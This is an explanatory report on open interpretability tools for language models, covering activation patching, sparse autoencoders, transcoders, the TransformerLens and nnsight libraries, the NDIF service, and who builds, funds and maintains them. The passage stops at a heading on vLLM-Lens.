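# Open interpretability and safety tools: what frontier AI labs release and what independent groups build

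## What the tools are and what counts as supplying them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it turns an input into an answer. In behavioural testing, researchers give the model a task and record what it does, without examining its internals. AI safety researchers use both, for example to look for signs of deception or to find out whether a model could help with something dangerous. Most of them use software that others wrote, components that others trained, or websites that others pay to run.

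Some of these shared tools come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (chiefly Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI). The rest come from independent groups that don't train frontier models: university teams, nonprofits, government institutes, small companies and volunteers. How much each side supplies depends on what counts as a tool and what counts as supplying one.

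### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every possible next token.

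Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, and this makes the design unusually convenient to study. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the state after that layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) So the vector at any depth is just the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added up to that point. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from Anthropic, call this running vector the residual stream. They think of it as a "communication channel", since it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. In Pythia-70M, a small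 research model, it has 512 numbers per token. In large models it can have tens of thousands.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They differ from its weights, or parameters, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. The residual stream after layer 5 is one set of activations, and the output of layer 5's MLP is another.

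Someone who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface gets back text and perhaps a few probabilities. The model's activations never leave the company's hardware. To read or change them, a researcher has to run extra code partway through the model's computation, which requires the weights. Interpretability research outside the labs therefore relies almost entirely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A third party that has the weights can also run researchers' code for them. Behavioural testing works on closed models too.

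Interpretability work needs a model's activations as well as its weights. In common model code, the weights are easy to extract but the activations are much harder, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, a page in the documentation of one widely used library. Libraries usually solve this with hook points, which are named places in the model where the user can read or change activations. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that a hook point normally passes its input through unchanged, but the user can attach a function that copies, edits or replaces the vector.

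A typical use of these tools is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the residual stream after layer 5 at the word "France". They then run it on "The capital of Italy is", using a hook to substitute the saved vector at the word "Italy". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the information identifying the country was still at that word after layer 5. If the answer stays Rome, attention had probably moved the information elsewhere by then.

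### Sparse autoencoders

Hooks make it easy to extract a model's activations, but interpreting them is harder. A single neuron, the obvious unit to study, often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them in activation space overlap. Barez and colleagues warn that this is still a hypothesis for large models, since neurons can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons.

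A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small, separate network, which researchers train on activations from an existing model. Its job is to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called features, and each is a direction that ideally matches one recognisable concept. In its basic form the SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

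$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The code $z$ has one entry per feature, usually several times as many entries as $x$ has numbers. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

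$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the entries of $z$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so any feature activity increases the loss. Designers usually fix each feature direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the penalty by making the entries of $z$ tiny and the directions long.

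In this toy example, an SAE with four features and all offsets at zero receives an activation of three numbers, $x = (3, 4, 1)$. The labels are invented.

| Feature | Direction (decoder) | Encoder row | Encoder row times $x$ | Entry in $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Place name | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Inside brackets | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
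| French place name | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The decoder gives $1 \times (0,0,1) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 1)$, a perfect reconstruction from two active features. Three active features, with 3 units of "French", 4 of "place name" and 1 of "inside brackets", would also reconstruct it perfectly. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the sparsity penalty is $0.4 \times 6 = 2.4$ for the two-feature code and $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$ for the three-feature code, so training favours the two-feature code.

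The same arithmetic shows two known faults. First, the "French" feature stays at zero on a French place name, so anybody using it to detect French would miss this case. Barez and colleagues call this feature absorption, and give the example of a "starts with S" feature that can fail to respond to the word "short". Second, the SAE can lower its total loss further by understating both features. Entries of 0.8 and 4.8 leave a squared error of 0.08 but reduce the total loss to 2.32. Later designs replace the plain penalty largely to remove this shrinkage.

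In a real SAE, nobody picks the features' labels in advance. Researchers, or a language model they use, look for a pattern in the texts on which a feature is most active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature in a Pythia model that was active almost only on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the feature helps the model complete words like "let's".

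Who supplies SAEs depends partly on how hard they are to train and reproduce. Training one well takes skill as well as computing time. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 per cent of the features in the dictionary can be dead, meaning they almost never become active. Training is also not very repeatable, and according to Barez and colleagues, two runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. A finding about "feature 1,204" is therefore meaningful only for one particular set of SAE weights, so researchers who want to build on each other's findings should download the same set.

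### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state of the model. It does not explain how the model got from one state to the next. A transcoder is built almost identically, but its training target is different. It takes the input of a model component, usually an MLP, and learns to predict that component's output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's own output, computed from $x$ through the same kind of encoder and decoder. Suppose the MLP turns $(3, 4, 1)$ into $(0, 2, -1)$. An SAE on the MLP's input would aim to give back $(3, 4, 1)$, and a transcoder would aim for $(0, 2, -1)$. A good transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP, with a sparse list of features where the MLP had a tangle of neurons.

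What this buys is a clean way to say how much one feature contributes to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder row of feature $j$. The activity $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The product in brackets does not: it is a fixed connection strength that anyone can read off the weights. With SAEs on either side of an MLP there is no such fixed number, because the link runs through the MLP's neurons and changes with each input. Add a similar calculation for attention, repeat it across layers, keep the largest contributions, and the result is a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. The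 usual name for such a diagram of a single prompt is an attribution graph.

In a small test, human raters found transcoder features about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. The sample and the model are too small to show that either kind is more interpretable.

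### The layers of shared infrastructure

All of this depends on open model weights, because without models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, most outsiders would have no model to look inside. But these models are general-purpose products, and counting them as safety tools would overshadow everything else.

The software and data on top come in several layers, which differ a good deal in what they cost to provide.

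| Layer | What the user gets | Examples | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access libraries | Hook points or an equivalent, for many models | TransformerLens, nnsight | Programmers' time, year after year |
| Trained artefacts | Weights of SAEs or transcoders, ready to load | Gemma Scope | Computing time, mostly paid once |
| Published methods with code | A technique and a program that carries it out | circuit-tracer | Research time |
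| Hosting and interfaces | A website or service, with nothing to install | Neuronpedia | Servers and staff for as long as it runs |
| Behavioural test frameworks | Software that sets a model tasks and scores the results | Inspect, Petri | Programmers' time and the writing of tests |

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts interpretability libraries by the step of the analysis they serve: splitting a model to get at its activations, learning concepts from them, interpreting the concepts, and benchmarking. That is useful for choosing software, but grouping tools by the resources needed to produce them is better for asking who supplies what, because a company with many chips can supply quite different things from a volunteer working in the evenings.

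The layers also depend on one another. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* describes a program that draws attribution graphs. It needs TransformerLens or nnsight to access the model, and it loads transcoders from a list of released sets. People can also use it through Neuronpedia without installing anything. This could be counted as one tool or as at least four contributions.

### Four senses of "supply"

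Take the word "supply" apart and it covers four different jobs.

One way to supply a tool is to invent the method behind it, though it is often unclear who deserves credit. Cunningham and colleagues, who were among the first to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to language models, came from independent groups including EleutherAI and Apollo Research. A team at Anthropic published closely related work the same autumn, and both teams drew on decades of research into sparse coding. Credit for transcoders is similarly unclear, since Dunefsky and colleagues say that others had proposed the idea without exploring it.

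Paying for computing time is a separate job. It matters most for trained artefacts, which are expensive to make but nearly free to copy, so one organisation with spare chips can serve the whole field.

Writing the code is another way to supply a tool. A lot of published code is only a reference implementation, which developers release to show how a method works and may or may not promise to maintain.

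Supplying tools also includes maintaining them, which means fixing bugs, adding new models and answering users. This work is easy to overlook because it produces no paper, but the tools stop working without it. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, gives an example. Many researchers load models through Hugging Face's transformers library. In version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models began to return their activations in a different format, and many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message, though nobody had changed the interpretability code. Somebody has to find and fix such problems after each update.

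Four different parties can do these four jobs for a single tool. Suppose a student uses Neuronpedia to generate an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open-weight model. The method is Anthropic's. The transcoders come from Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind project, so Google paid to train them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the code library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its Fellows programme for outside researchers. Decode Research, the nonprofit behind Neuronpedia, now hosts the library in its code repository. When Neuronpedia announced support for the newer Gemma 3 models in January 2026, it thanked Hanna, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Chanin for the release that made this possible. Chanin also develops Decode's own SAE library.

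These divisions are less clear than that suggests. Two Anthropic researchers mentored the Fellows, and the library's paper, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), lists Hanna under the University of Amsterdam and Piotrowski under Anthropic. The code could fairly be credited to Anthropic, to a university, or to both. Neuronpedia's January post calls it Anthropic's library. A count based on such labels would credit Anthropic with the whole tool, including the transcoders that Google trained and the later work of people outside the company.

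## TransformerLens, a library built and kept up by independent researchers

TransformerLens is one of the two libraries circuit-tracer can use to read a model's activations. Neel Nanda wrote it in 2022, originally as EasyTransformer, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. Its basic design comes from a tool Anthropic built for its own staff, though TransformerLens itself has never been a frontier lab's product.

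### Origins in Anthropic's Garcon

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that internal tool. Researchers who study small models often attach a few lines of their own code to the model in an interactive notebook, but this doesn't work when the model is too big for a single computer. With Garcon, a researcher started a server that held the model, connected to it from a notebook, and read or changed activations at named "probe points", which worked much like hook points. For example, they could set one neuron to zero to see how the model behaved without it. Anthropic's team came to use Garcon for nearly all of its interpretability work.

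Anthropic published this description but kept the tool internal. The tool had only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied on Anthropic's own systems for running models across many chips. Elhage and colleagues therefore offered to talk to other labs that wanted to build something similar.

Independent researchers had nothing comparable. In his notes to version 1.0 of TransformerLens, Nanda recalls becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" after he left Anthropic. He found plenty of good software for training and using models, but very little for studying their internals. He says Garcon's interface inspired the core features, and thanks Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah for building it. TransformerLens therefore drew on an idea Anthropic had published and on Nanda's experience there, but its code was new.

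Garcon was for Anthropic's largest models, while Nanda wanted people to be able to try an idea within minutes on a small model in a browser notebook. He argued that many open problems didn't need a larger model.

### A patching experiment step by step

A TransformerLens user can cache activations by running a prompt once and saving the vectors from each hook point under its name. In activation patching, as in the France and Italy example, a hook function then inserts one of these vectors into another run.

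A common teaching exercise uses GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11) that OpenAI released in 2019, and a pair of prompts like these:

- Prompt A: "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to"
- Prompt B: "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to"

The natural next word is "Mary" in A and "John" in B. The prompts differ only in which name is repeated. They have the same number of tokens, so every position in A has a counterpart in B. The aim is to find where the model holds the information about the repeated name at each depth.

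The quantity to measure is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities, and here

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The ratio of the two probabilities is $e^{\text{LD}}$, so an LD of 4 makes "Mary" about 55 times as likely as "John". A difference is useful partly because anything that raises both names' scores equally cancels out.

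The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Run prompt A, cache its activations and record the logit difference, say $\text{LD}_A = 4$.
2. Run prompt B unchanged and record its logit difference, say $\text{LD}_B = -2$.
3. Run prompt B again with a hook function on the residual stream after one chosen layer. At one chosen word, the function replaces B's vector with the cached vector from A. The later layers run as usual.
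4. Record the new logit difference and work out how much of the gap between the two prompts the patch has closed:

$$R = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_B}{\text{LD}_A - \text{LD}_B}$$

An $R$ of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an $R$ of 1 means the model prefers "Mary" as strongly as if it had read prompt A. Researchers usually repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and every token, which here takes 12 × 14 = 168 short runs. The figures below are invented, but their pattern follows what is known about GPT-2 Small on this task.

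| Residual stream after | Word patched | LD after patching | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | The repeated name | 3.7 | 0.95 |
| Layer 4 | The final "to" | −1.9 | 0.02 |
| Layer 10 | The repeated name | −1.7 | 0.05 |
| Layer 10 | The final "to" | 3.9 | 0.98 |

The useful information is still at the repeated name after layer 4, but by layer 10 it has reached the final word, where the model makes its prediction. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention somewhere in layers 5 to 10 must have moved it. Each attention layer in GPT-2 Small has 12 parallel units called heads, and the researcher can look for the heads that moved the information by patching the output of one head at a time.

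A high $R$ shows that the vector contained the relevant information and that later layers used it, but not how the vector encoded it. The result also depends on the choice of prompts. The next word should be a person's name in both A and B, so this experiment can't show how the model predicts a name rather than another kind of word.

### The maintainers and their funding

Four people have led the project in turn, and the funding records for most of them are incomplete. Nanda was working as an independent researcher when Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast on AI risk. He names no funder in his notes on the library. He later moved to Google DeepMind, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as his affiliation, and by then he had handed over the library.

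Joseph Bloom, who had trained in computational biology, came next. In a profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, he described himself as independently funded and as one of two maintainers of TransformerLens. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the grants of the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, lists $50,000 for him to study decision transformers, models that choose actions in settings such as simple games. Donors on Manifund added $25,000 in July 2023, and in a later progress report there Bloom mentioned a further six months of funding from Lightspeed, another grant programme. His known grants were all for research rather than upkeep of the library, so he seems to have maintained it in time that donors had funded for other work. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

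In March 2024 Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes starting part-time in April and finding a backlog of code submitted by volunteers, much of it long unanswered. In his first month the project accepted about 30 of these contributions, from around 20 people.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues record that the Long-Term Future Fund granted Meyer $50,000 in August 2023 for open-source interpretability tools in general. In 2025 he asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 to spend two months redesigning the library, plus $3,000 for a mentee named Fabian. He estimated that managing the project for the rest of that year would cost $30,000. Nanda had suggested that he apply and funded the two months, declaring a conflict of interest because he had created the library. Meyer later reported that he had funding for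 full-time development until the end of the year, but didn't name the source.

Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, knew Meyer from an earlier job and began contributing in autumn 2025. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) writes that he became primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. He does not mention any funding.

All the money with a named source came from charitable funds and individual donors, in fairly small grants. The closest link to a frontier lab is Nanda's donation, which he made while working at one but described as his own decision. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported both Bloom and Meyer, is now closing. EA Funds, which runs it, is launching a Transformative AI Fund that will focus mainly on technical AI safety and governance, so similar grants may still be possible.

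### Why version 3.0 wraps models instead of rewriting them

Larson released version 3.0 on 17 April 2026, changing how the library loads models. Nanda's original design, HookedTransformer, was a single program that could imitate many models. To load Llama, for example, the library copied Llama's weights into its own code and adjusted the settings to match. Hook points had the same names in every model, so researchers could often run an experiment written for GPT-2 on another model just by changing the model's name.

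Each new architecture made more work for the maintainers because someone had to reimplement it by hand. Any small difference from the original could make the activations wrong without causing an error message. When Meyer spoke to users in 2024, he found that many didn't know how to add a model. Contributors also had trouble making sure that the library's scores matched those of the more widely used Hugging Face version. Companies released new designs faster than volunteers could reimplement them, and missing models became one of the most common complaints.

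Meyer listed three possible solutions: wrap the Hugging Face model, let people publish plug-ins for new models, or reuse more settings from one model to the next. He thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer, but version 3.0 uses the first. Its main component, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face model itself and adds hook points around its parts. Each architecture needs only an adapter, a short piece of code that matches the model's parts to a standard set such as embedding, attention and MLP. In Hugging Face's code, GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`. The adapters map both to `blocks`, so in either model a researcher can use `blocks.5.hook_in` to get the residual stream as it enters layer 5.

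Version 2.0 of the library supported roughly two dozen families of models. According to Larson, version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. The number of architectures is a better guide to how much has changed. Meyer put the number of models in version 2 at about 200, so the model count rose about 45-fold while the number of architectures only doubled. Much of the increase in models probably comes from variants, since an adapter for Llama also works for the many models that people have made by training Llama further. Supported models have not necessarily been tested, but the project publishes a table of those it has verified from end to end.

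With the new design, researchers who repeat an old experiment in version 3.0 may also get different activations from the same model. HookedTransformer made small edits to a model's weights on loading, such as shifting some of them to average zero, to simplify analysis. These edits change the activations but not the predicted probabilities. TransformerBridge leaves the weights alone unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

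Wrapping also makes TransformerLens more vulnerable to changes in Hugging Face's code, such as the update Dumas cites that silently broke interpretability experiments. The old library had some protection from such changes because it ran its own copy of each model, whereas the bridge runs Hugging Face's code directly. The project's new test suite compares each adapter's output with the original model's, which should catch some of these problems.

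TransformerLens has grown modestly since April. By June 2026 its maintainers said in the README, the project's front page, that it supported more than 50 architecture families. They still called support for Mamba experimental. Mamba models process text through a running internal state instead of attention, and the main benchmark doesn't cover them because it assumes a transformer. The maintainers wrote 81 separate tests for Mamba models.

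### Users and the reliance on one maintainer

In 2025 Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, while arguing for Meyer's funding request on Manifund, counted more than 500 public code repositories that rely on TransformerLens. They included some from Meta, a large AI developer, and from the safety groups Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. The count doesn't show how many of those projects are still active. The library is also established in teaching. Callum McDougall used it to write the interpretability tutorials for ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, and called it "invaluable" to the course, so many newcomers will run their first patching experiment with it.

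These users depend on one primary maintainer at a time. The handovers have worked so far, but they relied on personal contacts. Bloom mentioned the job while chatting with Meyer, and Meyer introduced a former colleague. The latest handover went fairly smoothly because Larson had already been contributing for months and could still ask Meyer for help. Meyer, by contrast, inherited a backlog in 2024 of volunteers' finished work that had gone unused because nobody was available to review it.

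Users rely on the maintainer for more than support for new models. Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version, and anyone with older code will have to rewrite part of it or stay on an old release. At launch, the bridge lacked the old option to split a model across several chips, which matters for larger models. Larson planned to develop a replacement within three months.

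Larson plans to reduce the load by making it easier for other people to add models. The project aims to document the process well enough that contributors can write an adapter without knowing how the bridge works. It also plans clearer error messages and a command that generates the outline of an adapter from a model's Hugging Face settings. Larson is also building a tool with which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes the first version of an adapter for a contributor to finish. Larson hopes to automate the whole job eventually.

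This is a good task for an AI model because the original is always available for comparison. But matching the original's output is a weaker test than it used to be. The old library produced the same scores only if it implemented every step of the model correctly. The bridge runs the original model, so the scores can match even when an adapter has put a hook point in the wrong place, such as before a rescaling step instead of after it. Someone still has to check that each hook point gives the activation its name describes.

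## nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric, built at a university

nnsight, the other library that circuit-tracer can use to reach a model's activations, comes from a group at Northeastern University in Boston led by the computer scientist David Bau. As with TransformerLens, a researcher can use it to read and change activations in the middle of a run. The difference is that the model can be on somebody else's machines. The group offers such machines as a free service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). "Inference" here means running a trained model, as opposed to training one.

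### Why the largest open models are hard to study

Running a model requires fitting its weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs about 810 GB, and a high-end research GPU typically has 80 GB. The weights alone therefore take eleven GPUs, usually spread over more than one machine, and the researcher's code has to handle a model split across them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at about 70 billion parameters for groups that already have such GPUs.

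To see which models researchers studied, the team started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability. They removed papers without model experiments, papers from before 2019, and papers that used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models. This left 184. For each one they took the largest model and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25 per cent. In 60.6 per cent of the papers published since February 2023, the largest model scored under 40 per cent. In 2019–20 the median open model that developers released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

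These figures are now old, but *NDIF*, the abstract of a 2026 conference poster from Northeastern University, still relies on the same 184 papers. The figures don't prove that researchers wanted bigger models and couldn't get them. Small models are quicker to work with, and Nanda built TransformerLens on the view that many open problems didn't need a larger one. Some of the scores are estimates, because the team filled in missing MMLU results using models of similar size.

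### The intervention graph

With ordinary hooks, the experiment runs inside the same program as the model, so anyone who wants to run the experiment must also run the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues separated the two. In a block of code, the user writes normal PyTorch instructions that refer to parts of the model. (PyTorch is the standard Python library for neural networks.) nnsight doesn't run these instructions immediately but records each one as a node in a graph. The user's computer holds only an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. When the block ends, nnsight converts the graph to text and sends it to the server. The server carries out the instructions while the model runs, then returns only the values the user asked to save.

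The model is itself a graph, with a set $V$ of values and a set $A$ of operations. The experiment is a second, much smaller graph with its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of links join them:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The links in $\mathcal{G}$, called getters, carry values from the model into the experiment, and the links in $\mathcal{S}$, called setters, carry results back into the model. The joined graph must not contain a loop. An experiment can therefore copy the output of layer 5 into layer 20, but not the reverse in one run, because layer 5 finishes before layer 20 runs.

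The paper's main example changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on the prompt "The truth is the". Slightly condensed, the experiment is:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    answer = model.output.save()
```

Here `down_proj` is the last step of the MLP in layer 16, about halfway through the model. It takes the activity $a_i$ of each of the MLP's 14,336 neurons, multiplies it by that neuron's own direction $w_i$, and adds up the results to get the update for the residual stream. The middle line sets three of those activities to 10 at the last token (the −1). The residual stream after the layer therefore changes by

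$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in \{394,\,5490,\,8929\}} (10 - a_i)\, w_i$$

All later layers use the changed vector, and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The same experiment takes six lines with standard PyTorch hooks. This test demonstrates the software on one prompt, so it is weak evidence about how Llama represents truth in general.

Without `remote=True`, the same code runs on the user's own computer. A researcher can get an experiment working there on a small model, then run it remotely on a large one by changing the model's name and adding the flag, though the names of the model's parts in the code may also need to change.

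The UK AI Security Institute developers who built *vLLM-Lens*, a later tool, found the recorded graph hard to debug. *nnsight* has since changed, and its developers released version 0.8.4 in November 2026. NDIF's current description of the package presents the user's block as ordinary Python that runs in step with the model, with each line taking effect when the model reaches the part it refers to.

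### Sharing one model among many users

Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers run any code on the server. That made it unsafe to share a model, so each researcher had to start a separate copy. On NDIF, many users can share a model that is already loaded. Each user's changes apply only to their own run, and they work with a copy of the parameters, so they can't alter the model for anyone else.

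At the time of the paper, the server shared the model among users by queuing their requests and running them one at a time. In a test with up to 100 simulated users, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. The team planned to combine several people's experiments into a single run of the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a machine that had four dedicated H100 GPUs by running activation patching on 32 "John and Mary" sentences.

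| Model | Where it ran | Loading (seconds) | Patching (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Own machine | 6.0 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NDIF | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Own machine | 43.6 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | NDIF | 0.7 | 2.37 |

All the time NDIF saves comes from not having to load the model. The patching itself was slower on NDIF because the request has to travel over the network, and the team found the same for all eight sizes of another model family. Researchers with the right GPUs can load the model once and run many experiments on it, so on these figures their own machine would overtake NDIF after about 8 batches with the 8B model and a little over 100 with the 70B model. NDIF is therefore mainly useful to the majority of researchers, who don't have four H100s.

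The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a large model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction. NDIF was much faster at patching, because with Petals the activations have to go to the user's computer for editing and then back.

On a local machine, nnsight did patching about as fast as TransformerLens and two other libraries. The old design of TransformerLens, which converted each model's weights, took about three times as long to load a model. The team concluded that people working locally should choose a library by its features and ease of use.

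### Public money and paid engineers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF through a $9 million grant to Northeastern. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, gives the term as four years, from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF commits the money in stages, with $1.6 million committed at the start and a total of $6.2 million by August 2025. The full grant averages $2.25 million a year, while the known grants to TransformerLens' maintainers were mostly in the tens of thousands. However, the NSF money has to cover more, including a national training programme for researchers and students.

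The GPUs belong to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Some of the paper's authors also had support from Manifund and from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The funders they thank include no frontier lab.

Upkeep is part of the staff's job at NDIF, which lists three software engineers, including principal engineer Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, and an outreach manager, alongside Bau and four other professors. Its eleven outside advisers all work at universities or academic computing centres. This arrangement is more stable than relying on one maintainer funded by successive grants, but it is also temporary and ends in April 2028.

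### Hosted models and users

NDIF's undated home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters) as "warm". Presumably the hot models are always loaded and the warm ones are loaded on request. This is plausible given NDIF's hardware, which consists of one machine with eight H200 GPUs (about 1,130 GB of memory) and six machines with four smaller GPUs each. Llama 405B and DeepSeek R1 together would need nearly 1,500 GB, even with R1 at one byte per parameter, so the large machine can't hold both at once. Users can also request other open models. The examples in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator.

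The headline models are old for this field. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025, and there are now open-weight models with a trillion parameters. The models' age hardly matters for many questions about how language models work, but it does matter to anyone who wants to study how the newest ones behave.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used nnsight or NDIF's servers, and more than 1,200 members in its online chat community. The paper count shows that the library is well established, but it is weaker evidence of how much the servers are used, because it doesn't separate researchers who used NDIF's GPUs from those who ran nnsight without them.

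The library is open to anyone, but the servers are for education and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. People who don't write code can run some experiments in a web application called Workbench.

### nnterp and its standard names

nnsight works on Hugging Face's own version of each model, so it inherits the different names that GPT-2, Llama and other models use for the same parts. Dumas wrote nnterp as a thin layer on top that renames the parts, so that `layers_output[5]` means the same thing in every supported model. It covers more than 50 model variants. TransformerLens arrived at much the same design in version 3.0, from the opposite direction.

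nnterp also runs a few checks whenever it loads a model. It tests whether the activations have the expected shape, whether each set of attention weights adds up to 1, and whether changing an activation changes the output. These checks caught Hugging Face's silent format change on the day it came out. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that subtler bugs could get past them. Dumas worked in France, outside the NDIF team, but Northeastern now presents nnterp as one of NDIF's three core tools, with nnsight and Workbench.

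### A European pilot

NDIF publishes its server code, so other institutions can run it themselves. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany did this in a six-week pilot in May and June 2025. The group had eight GPUs with 48 GB each and accepted 16 researchers from seven countries out of 29 applicants. GPT-2 Small ran on one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on two, and a 70-billion-parameter one on five.

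Use grew to more than 700 requests on the busiest day. Participants rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. About half of them thought the service saved them 10 to 30 per cent of their time, a third estimated 30 to 50 per cent, and one person estimated more. These results are weak evidence because, as Heithoff and colleagues say, few participants gave feedback. The percentages match what six respondents would produce.

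The researchers mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and only occasionally the 70-billion one, even though they had free access to a large model and had been picked partly because they needed heavy computing. GPT-2 Small runs on a laptop. Habit, speed and a six-week deadline may all have played a part, but the pattern suggests that free access alone wouldn't close the gap in the 184-paper survey.

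The pilot was also limited by data transfer, as any remote service is, and some participants waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. Saving the residual stream after every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama takes about 1.3 MB per token, so 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each come to roughly 130 GB. It's far better to do the analysis on the server and send back only the result, but the pilot had no built-in support for training sparse autoencoders, one of the jobs that need the most data. Other complaints were about frozen models and interrupted runs. The university has kept the server running for selected users.

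### vLLM-Lens, for groups with their own GPUs

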